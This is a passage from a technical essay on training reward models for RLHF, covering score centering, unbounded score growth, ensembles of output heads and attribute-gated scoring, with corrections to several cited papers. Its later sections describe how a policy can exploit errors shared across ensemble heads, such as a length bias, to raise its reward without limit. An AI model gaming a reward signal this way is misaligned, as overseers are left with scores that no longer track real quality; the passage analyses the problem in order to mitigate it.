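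### The centering penalty and the reason for it

Eisenstein and colleagues needed to remove these offsets because they wanted to combine several reward models into an ensemble. A cautious ensemble scores each answer with the minimum or median of the models' scores. They point out that these statistics are meaningless if each model has its own zero, which can be shown with just two models and two answers.

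| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | −1 | A |
| Model 2 | −2 | 2 | B |
| Minimum of the two | −2 | −1 | B |
| Model 2 with 10 added | 8 | 12 | B |
| New minimum | 1 | −1 | A |

Adding 10 to both of model 2's scores leaves its loss and the difference between its scores unchanged, yet the ensemble's choice switches from B to A. The minimum is now model 1's score for both answers, so model 2 no longer affects the choice. With three models whose offsets lie far apart, the median similarly reduces to the score of the model with the middle offset. The mean avoids this problem because an offset in one model shifts the mean equally for both answers.

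Their remedy is to pull the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Written as a loss to be minimised, the full objective for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})+\eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}}+r_{\text{rejected}})^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The printed version in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper has a sign error. It adds the squared sum to a log-likelihood that training maximises, which would reward large sums and send the scores off to infinity. The term should have a minus sign there. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, a paper on training models with plausible wrong answers, write the penalty as part of a minimised loss, with the correct plus sign.

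Not every reward model needs this treatment. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a model trained on labels for individual answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, has no free offset, because each label applies to a single score.

### Splitting a pair into its gap and its sum

Let $d$ be the score gap of a pair and $s$ the sum of its two scores. The scores are then

$$r_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{s+d}{2},\qquad r_{\text{rejected}}=\frac{s-d}{2},$$

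and the loss with centering becomes $-\log\sigma(d)+\eta s^2$. The first term contains only the gap and the second only the sum. For a pair whose scores can move independently of all others, the best sum is therefore zero whatever the gap, and the push on the gap is the same as without the penalty. The scores 101.2 and 100.2 would drift to 0.5 and −0.5. The ranking and the predicted preference of 73% would not change.

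This casts doubt on Di and colleagues' claim that the penalty makes it easier to separate good answers from bad ones. Their evidence is that chosen and rejected answers form two clearly distinct groups in their reward model's score distributions, but centering can produce this pattern without improving any comparison. Suppose the two answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and the two answers to another score −1 and −2. The scores of the chosen answers (3 and −1) overlap with those of the rejected ones (2 and −2). After centering each pair around zero, both chosen answers score 0.5 and both rejected answers −0.5. The groups no longer overlap, but the model had already ranked both pairs correctly, and the gap within each pair is still 1.

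### When centering does change the gaps

The split between centering and score size holds only for isolated pairs. It fails, for example, when the same answer appears in several pairs. Suppose annotators rank three answers, which gives three pairs, and the model scores the answers 2, 0 and −2. The sums of the pairs are 2, 0 and −2, so the squared sums add up to 8. The penalty is positive even though the scores already average zero. Halving the scores to 1, 0 and −1 reduces the total to 2, and it reaches zero only when all three scores are zero.

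For $n$ answers compared in every possible pair, expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i+r_j)^2=(n-2)\sum_i r_i^2+\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2.$$

The second term centers the scores. The first penalizes their size, but only when there are three or more answers, since it is zero for two. On rankings of several answers, such as InstructGPT's, the centering penalty would therefore also limit the scale of the scores. With three answers and $\eta=0.01$, the loss is lowest when the scores are about 2.9, 0 and −2.9, whereas without the penalty it would have no minimum.

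Shared network weights are another exception. A linear scalar head multiplies a hidden vector $h$ (the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer) by a weight vector $w$ to get the score, $r=w\cdot h$. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the centering penalty changes $w$ by $-2\alpha\eta s\,(h_{\text{chosen}}+h_{\text{rejected}})$, which in turn changes the gap by

$$-2\alpha\eta s\left(\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}\rVert^2-\lVert h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert^2\right).$$

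When the penalty changes the final layer's weights, the gap stays the same only if the two hidden vectors have the same length. If they point in nearly the same direction and their lengths differ by 1%, the gap changes by only about half a percent of the change in the sum. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) plots the lengths for two reward models, and within each model they differ by a few percent at most. The penalty also changes the weights in earlier layers. No similarly simple formula gives the effect of those changes on the gap, so accuracy tests are needed to show whether they help or hurt.

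In principle, the most worrying exception seems to arise when annotators compare good answers only with good ones and bad answers only with bad ones. Suppose four answers to one prompt have true qualities of 3, 2, −2 and −3, and annotators compare only the first two with each other and the last two with each other. The centering penalty pulls the average of each pair to zero, so the scores become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The second-best answer now scores below the third-best, and the best answer only ties with the third-best. The plain loss would not determine the order between the pairs either, but it would let the network apply what it learned elsewhere about good and bad answers. The penalty works against this, though only weakly if $\eta$ is small.

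The same thing happens across prompts. If a strong model wrote both answers to one question and a weak model wrote both answers to another, centering gives the two pairs the same average score. A centered score of zero means "about as good as the answers that annotators compared for prompts like this one", and is weak evidence of the answer's absolute quality.

### Where the offset matters and where it cancels

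Best-of-n selection compares answers to one prompt, and adding the same constant to all of them leaves the winner unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is less obvious. For a given prompt, the objective with an offset is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)+C(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+C(x).$$

The offset adds the same amount to the objective of every possible policy, so the best policy remains the best.

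An offset in the scores can still make training noisier on the way to that optimum. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning makes a sampled answer more probable in proportion to its score. If two answers score 1 and −1, the algorithm reinforces the first and suppresses the second. With an offset of 10 they score 11 and 9, and it reinforces whichever one it samples. The effect of the offset averages out only over many samples, because probabilities must sum to one. Reducing this noise is probably the best argument for calling centering a stabilising technique. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes a similar case for a prompt-specific constant that brings the average reward for each prompt close to zero, which is meant to help stabilise training across prompts.

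Many current algorithms already remove the offset themselves. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Di and colleagues use, samples several answers to each prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

An offset raises $r_i$ and the mean equally and doesn't change the standard deviation, so it cancels. It also cancels in REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the algorithm that Hong and colleagues use, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. A developer who feeds a single reward model's raw scores into either algorithm therefore gains nothing by removing the offset first. Subtracting the average over a batch of different prompts would not be enough to remove the offsets, because each prompt has its own.

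Per-prompt offsets become a problem again whenever scores are cut off at fixed limits. Di and colleagues clip their reward model's scores to the range from −3.5 to 3.5 and round them to one of eleven values before combining them with other rewards. If a prompt had an offset of 10, nearly all of its answers would get the maximum value, and standardising afterwards could not recover the lost differences. Centering the reward model therefore makes sense for their system, whether or not it improves the ranking.

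The table below summarises these effects and compares them with those of a change in scale.

| Use of the scores | Adding a different constant for each prompt | Doubling all of one model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | No change | No change |
| Predicted preference | No change | Moves further from 50% |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | No change | As if $\lambda$ were halved |
| Rewards standardised within a group | No change | No change |
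| Keeping answers above a threshold | Changes which answers pass | Changes which pass, unless the threshold is zero |
| Comparing answers across prompts | Can change the order | No change |
| Minimum over several models | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

### Subtracting a mean after training

A developer can center the scores without changing the loss by subtracting an average score after training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for the company's TRL training library, presents the learned penalty as an alternative and suggests a weight of 0.01.

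Subtracting the average leaves every gap between scores unchanged, so it can't harm the ranking. If the average comes from the starting policy's answers, zero represents that policy's average score, so a positive score means better than average for that policy. But if two prompts have offsets of 12 and 8, subtracting the average of 10 still leaves them 4 apart. This is enough to distort a minimum over several models' scores, so subtraction would not have solved Eisenstein and colleagues' problem.

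A developer could instead sample several answers to each prompt from the starting policy, score them, and subtract their average from the prompt's scores. This removes $C(x)$ exactly, because the average includes the same offset. The average still has sampling error, typically about 0.5 for 16 answers if scores for the prompt have a standard deviation of 2. For an ensemble, this error would mostly be harmless if all the models scored the same 16 answers, because each model's scores would then be relative to the same reference set. The method requires extra generation and scoring for every new prompt.

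The learned penalty needs no extra samples at inference and can reduce differences between prompts. But it works on a new prompt only as well as the network has learned to predict the right level for that prompt, and it has the side effects on gaps described above. Best-of-n selection needs none of these methods. For an ensemble or a threshold, subtracting a separate average for each prompt seems the safest choice when the developer can draw the extra samples it requires.

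### Why scores grow without limit

Centering an isolated pair fixes its sum but allows its gap to keep growing. Whether the gaps as a whole have a natural limit depends on the data. Call a dataset separable if some setting of the network's weights gives the chosen answer the higher score in every pair. Now multiply all scores by a number $c$. The total loss and its slope are

$$L(c)=-\sum_i\log\sigma(c\,d_i),\qquad L'(c)=-\sum_i d_i\,\sigma(-c\,d_i).$$

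If every gap $d_i$ is positive, every term in the slope is negative, so increasing $c$ always lowers the loss, which approaches zero without reaching it. If even one pair is in the wrong order, the loss eventually rises as $c$ grows, because the correct pairs' terms in the slope shrink toward zero while the wrong pair's term is positive and approaches the size of its gap. For example, if nine pairs have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of −1, the best scale is $c=\log 9$, or about 2.2.

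Mistaken labels therefore limit the scores only while the model fails to fit them. A large network trained on the same data several times can often memorise the mistakes too, which makes the data separable and removes the limit.

Growth without limit can still be slow. If we make the simplifying assumption that each pair moves independently, the gap grows with the logarithm of training time, so reaching a gap of 10 takes about 150 times as much training as reaching a gap of 5. Optimisers that compensate for small gradients, such as Adam, can speed this up considerably.

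The scaling result that Afsharrad and colleagues prove for their ordinal model (their Theorem 3.1) is the counterpart for learned thresholds: when every training pair falls inside the interval for its grade, the loss tends to zero as the common factor $c$ on scores and thresholds goes to infinity. The reason is easy to see for a pair with gap $d$ in the interval from $a$ to $b$. The probability of the correct grade is

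$$\sigma(c(b-d))-\sigma(c(a-d)),$$

and as $c$ grows, the first term rises to 1 and the second falls to 0. The theorem concerns scores and thresholds together, so it doesn't directly describe the plain Bradley-Terry loss. But that loss behaves like a model with a single threshold fixed at zero, and the calculation above gives the same conclusion.

Their training curves match the theorem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded comparisons, with three strengths of penalty on the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, scores kept rising for chosen answers and falling for rejected ones, and they diverged even more on evaluation data than on training data. With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, the evaluation scores settled around 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

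With the weaker penalty of 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable phases. Scores became less reliable during these jumps, so Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from those periods. With the penalty at 1, the thresholds settled quickly.

Penalising the thresholds doesn't quite guarantee a finite optimum, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. The top grade has no upper threshold, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and the gap for an isolated "much better" pair could grow without limit even with every threshold fixed. In practice the pairs share a network, and the lower grades, which do have upper thresholds, probably limit the gaps in the top one. The penalty doesn't center the scores either, because the ordinal loss depends only on gaps. On the training data, scores settled at about 0 to 2 for chosen answers and about −2 to −4 for rejected ones, so the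 midpoint was near −1.

### How to tell a scale effect from an improvement

Even if a single model's scores grow without limit, its rankings don't change as long as all the scores grow by the same factor. Such a change of scale can still alter an ensemble's rankings. In the earlier example, dividing model 2's scores by 4 gives −0.5 and 0.5, and the minimum then favours A over B, just as it did after the shift by 10. Centering alone therefore doesn't make the scores of different models comparable.

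Score scale can also distort comparisons between training methods. Afsharrad and colleagues measured how far the rejected answer outscored the chosen one in pairs that a plain Bradley-Terry model and their ordinal model ranked wrongly. The average gap was 3.83 for the plain model, with extremes near 20, and 0.50 for the ordinal model, with none above 2.5. They conclude that the ordinal model makes much less severe errors. But dividing all of the plain model's scores by 8 would reduce its average gap to 0.48 and its largest to about 2.5 without changing any ranking. Showing that the ordinal model's errors are milder would require comparing them with each model's typical score gap.

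A gap of 20 in favour of the worse answer is still a problem, because it means the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a false judgement. In reinforcement learning without rescaling, one answer with an undeserved score of 20 can also dominate an update. The problem with large scores is perhaps less their average size than that they may grow unevenly, leaving some bad answers far above the rest.

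Hong and colleagues offer an account of where the growth happens. They write the score as

$$r=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weight vector $w$ and the hidden vector $h$. The gap is likewise the length of $w$ times the length of $h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}$ times the cosine of an angle. The gradient on $w$ has length $\sigma(-d)\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rVert$. Early in training the second factor is small, because a language model's hidden vectors start out close together. Later the first factor is small, because the gap has grown. The head therefore barely changes, and in their experiments its length stayed within about 2% of its initial value of 1. So the growth has to come from the hidden vectors, and they observed the distance between chosen and rejected vectors increasing steadily during training.

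From this they hypothesise that excessive variation in the length of the hidden vectors is a major cause of overoptimisation. They use "overoptimisation" to describe a reward model that improves on familiar data but not on new prompts or answers, which is closer to what Lambert calls overfitting. The algebra supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Growing gaps between vectors do not imply growing variation in length, because two vectors can move far apart by turning in different directions while keeping the same length. Experiments are needed to test whether that variation harms the model's judgement.

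### Penalties on the size of scores

The most direct way to stop the growth is to penalise the squares of the scores:

$$\eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}}^2+r_{\text{rejected}}^2)=\frac{\eta}{2}(s^2+d^2).$$

The right-hand side is a centering penalty plus a penalty on the gap. For an isolated pair, the sum of the scores goes to zero and the gap $d$ settles where $\sigma(-d)=\eta d$. Weights $\eta$ of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 give gaps of about 5.2, 3.4 and 1.6, which correspond to predicted preferences of 99%, 97% and 84%.

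Both the effect and the drawback resemble those of label smoothing. For a 75% majority, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowers the optimal score gap from 1.10 to about 0.74, which implies a majority of only 68%.

Hong and colleagues compare their own method with three other losses that treat score size differently. One is the hinge loss. Another divides the gap by the combined size of the two scores:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{chosen}}^2+r_{\text{rejected}}^2}}\right).$$

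Doubling both scores leaves this loss unchanged, so it doesn't push them to grow. In terms of the gap $d$ and the sum $s$, the fraction is $\sqrt{2}\,d/\sqrt{s^2+d^2}$, which can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$ and equals it when the sum is zero and the gap is positive. The normalised loss therefore also centers the pair, making it an exception to the rule that offsets don't affect the loss. But scores of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same loss as 10 and −10, and the predicted preference can't exceed $\sigma(\sqrt{2})$, or about 80%.

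The remaining loss is designed to make scores grow. It adds $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}})-\log\sigma(-r_{\text{rejected}})$ to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above zero and those of rejected answers below it. Hong and colleagues included it as an extreme case and expected it to do worse than the plain loss. For any given gap, the added terms are lowest when the two scores sum to zero. The loss therefore centers the scores while driving them apart, so a poor result would be stronger evidence against growth than against centering.

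### The batch-wise penalty

Hong and colleagues' own proposal, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, replaces the sum over a pair with the average over a whole batch, the group of pairs that the model processes in one training step. For a batch of $B$ pairs, it adds $\lambda$ times

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}}=\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(r_{i,\text{chosen}}+r_{i,\text{rejected}}\right)\right)^{2}$$

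to the Bradley-Terry loss, where $\lambda$ here is the weight of the penalty. They describe it as a way to hold back scores of extreme size.

The formula doesn't obviously do that. Suppose a batch contains two pairs, one with scores of 6 and 4 and the other with scores of −4 and −6. The average is zero, so the batch-wise penalty is zero, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues' squared sums add up to 200. A pair with scores of 100 and −100 also goes unpenalised. As written, the penalty mainly fixes the average score, which a developer could do by subtracting one number after training.

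It does put some pressure on individual prompts, because batches are random and their averages fluctuate. If $a_i$ is the average of the two scores in pair $i$, and $\mu$ is the mean of these averages over the whole dataset, then for randomly drawn pairs the expected penalty is

$$\mu^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)}{B}.$$

The second term penalises differences between pairs, as ordinary centering does, but it weakens as the batch grows. With one pair per batch, the method matches Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, apart from a factor of 4. With 64 pairs, the penalty on differences between prompts is 64 times weaker. Neither term depends on the gap between the two scores in a pair.

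Hong and colleagues explain the effect on extreme scores with a gradient that is proportional to each answer's own score, $r_{i,j}/B$, where $j$ stands for chosen or rejected. But differentiating their formula gives the batch average divided by $B$, which is the same for every answer in the batch. The gradient they print belongs to a different penalty:

$$\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(r_{i,\text{chosen}}^2+r_{i,\text{rejected}}^2\right),$$

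the average squared score. This one would indeed hold back outliers, and it would limit every gap as well. For the batch with scores of 6, 4, −4 and −6, it equals 26.

The experiments found that the hidden vectors varied less in length with the penalty than without it. How to interpret this depends on whether the training code follows the printed gradient or the formula. If it follows the printed gradient, the method is an ordinary penalty on score size, and the result is expected. If it follows the formula, the benefit must come through the shared weights or from the small pull on individual pairs, and the explanation in terms of extreme scores doesn't hold.

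## What derivations show about multiple output heads

Margins, weights and centering change the loss but keep the usual network, in which one head turns the hidden vector into one score. A developer can instead attach several heads to the same network. Papers use this description for at least three different designs, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three designs that share a name

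In a multi-head ensemble, every head is trained to predict the same preference. Each head turns the shared network's hidden vector $h$ into its own score, and a fixed rule merges the scores. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses three linear heads and takes the lowest score as a precaution, because the reward model may be unreliable on answers where the heads disagree.

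Attribute heads also take one hidden vector as input, but each scores a different quality, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. They are usually trained on ratings of single answers, and the final score is a weighted sum of their outputs. Disagreement between them doesn't indicate uncertainty, because an answer can be both helpful and unsafe.

An auxiliary head trains the model on a second task but does not contribute to the final score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) keeps the language model's original output layer as an auxiliary head beside the new reward head, and both take the same hidden vectors as input. During training, the reward head learns from preferences while the original layer continues to predict text.

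The same network can fall under different designs depending on how a developer uses it. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains a preference head and a set of attribute heads together and offers three scores: the preference head's output, the average of the attributes, or the average of both. If a developer uses only the preference head's output, the attribute heads are auxiliary.

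### Mean, minimum and penalties for disagreement

The common rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from an ensemble's heads are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests the first and third. Suppose three heads score two answers as follows.

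| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2.16 | −0.16 |
| Answer B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The mean picks A and the minimum picks B. The standard-deviation rule picks A if $\beta$ is below about 0.74 and B if it is above.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the mean isn't a cautious rule, because a single member that overestimates an answer raises the average. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member scores the answer correctly. But it is equally exposed to the opposite error, because if A is the better answer and head 3 scores it too low, that one head decides the outcome.

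Coste and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the variance, whereas Zhang and colleagues subtract $\beta$ times the standard deviation. In the example, the variance rule switches from A to B at $\lambda=0.25$. If all the scores were half as large, it would switch at 0.5, while the threshold for $\beta$ would stay at 0.74. A developer who subtracts the variance therefore has to retune $\lambda$ whenever the scale of the scores changes.

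Every rule for combining the heads' scores except the mean needs the heads to share a zero point, so *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, applies the centering penalty to each head. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), each head outputs a score and a standard deviation, and a squared-error loss keeps the heads on a common range. The score with the smallest standard deviation becomes the main reward estimate. This keeps less certain heads from affecting that estimate, but a head that gives a wrong score with a small standard deviation can then determine it alone.

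### Why averaging linear heads gives one linear head

If each head is linear, so that $r_i=w_i\cdot h$, the mean is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\cdot h=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\right)\cdot h=\bar w\cdot h.$$

A developer could replace ten linear heads with a single head that uses their average weights and get the same score for every possible answer. So if averaging linear heads beats a standard reward model, the benefit must come from how training with several heads changed the shared network.

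This effect does not occur with a frozen network, where averaging the heads only produces a single head that ordinary training might also have found. The same is nearly true if the loss applies to the average score. Each head then gets the same gradient, so the differences between heads never change, and their average moves exactly as one head would with a smaller step size.

Something new can happen only if each head has its own loss and the network trains too. The push on the chosen answer's hidden vector is then

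$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(-d_i)\,w_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the score gap according to head $i$. Heads that have the pair in the wrong order contribute most. At the start, all gaps are close to zero, so the push is about half the average weight vector. The average of $k$ independent random vectors is shorter than a typical one by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so three heads reduce the first push to about 58% of its usual size and ten heads to 32%. This might help, since Yang and colleagues worry that a randomly initialised head distorts useful features that the network learned in pretraining. But a single head with smaller initial weights would reduce the first push just as well.

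Because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, the loss of the mean score never exceeds the average of the heads' separate losses. However, this compares the mean score only with the heads being averaged, which may be worse than a head trained in the usual way.

The equivalence holds only for linear heads. *RewardUQ* uses small multi-layer networks as heads, and averaging their outputs is not the same as averaging their weights. For example, if two units compute $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$, the average of their outputs is $|z|/2$, but a unit with their average weight always outputs zero. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) face this problem when they merge several expert layers inside a reward model into one, so they call the merged model an approximation to an ensemble.

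The minimum of linear heads is nonlinear, even after training. Suppose $h$ has two coordinates and two heads each output a different one. The minimum gives 0 to the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but 1 to the point (1, 1) halfway between them. A linear head that gave 0 to the first two points would also give 0 to (1, 1). The minimum thus favours answers that score well on every head. Penalties on the variance or standard deviation are also nonlinear, so both kinds of rule can change which answer is chosen in ways that no single linear head could.

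### Where disagreement comes from

Taking the lowest score across heads or penalising their disagreement has no effect unless the heads disagree, which they may not. Suppose the network is frozen, no linear head can fit every pair, and the differences between paired training answers span the hidden space. The loss then has exactly one minimum, so heads trained to completion on the same data would all reach the same weights, wherever they started.

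Stopping training early is therefore one reason the heads disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes a typical construction, which *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also uses. The developers first train a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with one reward head for one epoch (one pass through the data, here 4,125 steps). They then add nine more heads, freeze the rest of the network, and train all ten heads for only half an epoch.

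The heads' initial weights are another source of disagreement. For one pair, the gradient on a linear head is a multiple of $h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}$, so plain gradient descent changes the head only in directions in which the paired training answers differ. In any other direction, each head keeps its random starting weights. This is attractive because the heads learn to agree in the trained directions while still disagreeing in the rest. *RewardUQ* strengthens the effect by penalising each head's distance from its initial weights. But the scale of the disagreement is arbitrary, since doubling the spread of the initial weights doubles the disagreement in untrained directions even though the training data provide no new information.

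Developers can also train the heads on different data. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* assigns each training example to one head at random. Coste and colleagues decided against training their separate models on subsets of the data because less data made each model worse. This effect is probably smaller for heads, since the shared network still learns from every example.

Ahmed and colleagues rely on different starting weights and training to produce enough diversity, but Zhang and colleagues expect a shared network to limit that diversity considerably.

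### Why heads share blind spots

The simplest limit is that each head's score depends only on the hidden vector, so adding heads can't recover information that the network has discarded. If the network maps a correct proof and a subtly wrong one to the same vector, each head gives both proofs the same score, and the heads' outputs show no uncertainty about the comparison.

A small ensemble also fails to detect changes to $h$ in many directions. With three linear heads, the disagreement depends only on $(w_1-w_2)\cdot h$ and $(w_1-w_3)\cdot h$. In a model with 2,048-dimensional hidden vectors, like the Gemma model above, $h$ can move in 2,046 independent directions without changing either number. Movement in these directions can still raise all three scores equally. A random change in $h$ would usually cause some disagreement, but the changes produced by optimising a policy aren't random.

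*RewardUQ* includes a method that closes this gap, a Bayesian linear head. It uses one head and estimates the uncertainty of its score as

$$u=\sqrt{h^{\top}H^{-1}h},\qquad H=\sum (h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})^{\top}+\lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ here sets the prior uncertainty. Uncertainty is low in directions the training pairs covered well and high elsewhere, but never zero. An ensemble's standard deviation has the same form, with the spread of a few sampled heads in place of $H^{-1}$. The Bayesian head still can't detect anything the hidden vector omits.

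Perhaps the most serious limit is that all the heads can share the same error. Suppose the training data slightly favours longer answers, all three heads learn this, and the policy moves its answers a distance $t$ in the "longer" direction of the hidden space. Suppose also that the heads' scores start equal and rise by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 per unit of distance. The minimum then rises by 0.6 per unit without limit. The standard deviation grows by 0.16 per unit, so a penalty of $\beta$ times the standard deviation outweighs the rise in the mean only if $\beta$ is above about 4.9. A variance penalty grows with $t^2$, so it eventually outgrows the rise in the mean, but with $\lambda=0.5$ the combined score peaks only after the mean has risen by 24 points. Hidden vectors vary little in length in real networks, so the policy may never reach that point.

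Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for ensembles of whole models. These estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The researchers found that models from the same pretraining run were less diverse than models from different runs. Linear heads share both the pretraining run and nearly all of the fine-tuned network, so they probably share even more errors.

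### Turning attributes into one score

ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is the standard example of attribute heads. It starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and replaces the head with a linear layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. This layer is trained with squared error on eight datasets of absolute ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that converting such ratings to pairs discards information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 becomes the same training example as a pair rated 2 and 3.

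A second network, the gate, reads the hidden vector at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i-\lambda_i r_{\text{verbosity}}\big),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for attribute $i$ on prompt $x$. The subtraction is there because most of the attributes correlated with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed that bias on to the final score. The authors freeze everything else and train the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, after multiplying $R$ by a learned constant that starts at 100. At that starting value, a gap of 0.01 between two answers counts as a gap of 1 in the loss.

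The gate varies the weights on helpfulness and safety by prompt because the two attributes can conflict. On a prompt asking for help with something dangerous, an answer that complies gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.3 and 0.9. The refusal wins only if helpfulness has less than 57% of the weight. On a maths problem, a correct solution gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, while a vaguer one gets 0.7 and 1.0, because the safety head produces noise on harmless prompts. The correct solution wins only if helpfulness has more than 60% of the weight. No fixed pair of weights ranks both prompts correctly, but a gate can give helpfulness 20% of the weight on the first and 90% on the second.

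Attribute heads combined with fixed weights are equivalent to one linear head, by the same algebra as for averaged heads, while a gate makes them equivalent to a different linear head for each prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors for overall analyses but warns that no single direction can represent the gated model. In best-of-n selection on one prompt, however, the gate's weights are constant, so ArmoRM ranks the answers exactly as some ordinary linear head would. In that case, the attributes add a readable breakdown of the score and a way to choose the head.

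The gate can also assign poor weights. Its only input is the prompt, so a dangerous request that resembles a programming question may get a low weight on safety. It learns how to trade off the objectives from the preference pairs, so it reproduces whatever compromise the annotators made.

A weighted sum also lets a gain on one attribute offset a loss on another. In an average, a gain of 2 on helpfulness outweighs a loss of 1 on any other attribute with the same weight. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* argues that several attributes make a reward model harder to exploit, because a policy can't maximise the overall score by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity, but an average allows this. Only a rule such as taking the minimum score would force the policy to keep every attribute's score high, and that would require ratings on comparable scales.

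ArmoRM's correction for verbosity is also incomplete. It sets each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected attribute has zero rank correlation with verbosity on one dataset, but this does not guarantee zero rank correlation for the weighted sum of the attributes. Zero Pearson correlation for each attribute would guarantee zero Pearson correlation for the sum if the weights were fixed, but a gate that favours different attributes on prompts that call for long answers could bring the correlation back.

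### How an auxiliary head changes the network

An auxiliary head leaves the formula for the score alone, so, like averaging, it can help only through the shared network. Yang and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two tasks. If the new reward head drags the hidden vectors somewhere strange, the old output layer predicts text badly and the text loss pulls them back.

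The derivation of the text loss starts from a contest in which the reward model minimises its usual loss while an adversarial policy looks for high-scoring answers. Under a KL penalty, the policy's best response has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the contest into a reward loss plus two text losses. One is the DPO loss, and the other raises the probability of the chosen answers. The reward scores fully determine the policy in this derivation, but in the trained model the text layer has its own weights and is linked to the scores only through the hidden vectors. The derivation therefore suggests the design but does not prove that it resists an adversary.

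The simplest version uses only the chosen answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the text layer assigns to the answer, and $\beta$ is a constant. The slope with respect to $\log\pi$ has a magnitude between $\beta/2$ and $\beta$, and is practically $\beta$ for a long answer because its total probability is tiny. So this is ordinary training on the chosen answers with a different weight.

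*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* objects that predicting text and judging answers are conflicting goals, which makes training unstable and sensitive to $\alpha$. Its authors prefer attribute ratings as the second task, and they offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone then works well. If the features are bounded and attribute ratings tend to rise with preference, the average attribute score $r_m$ and the preference score $r_s$ satisfy

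$$r_m\ge c\,r_s-\varepsilon$$

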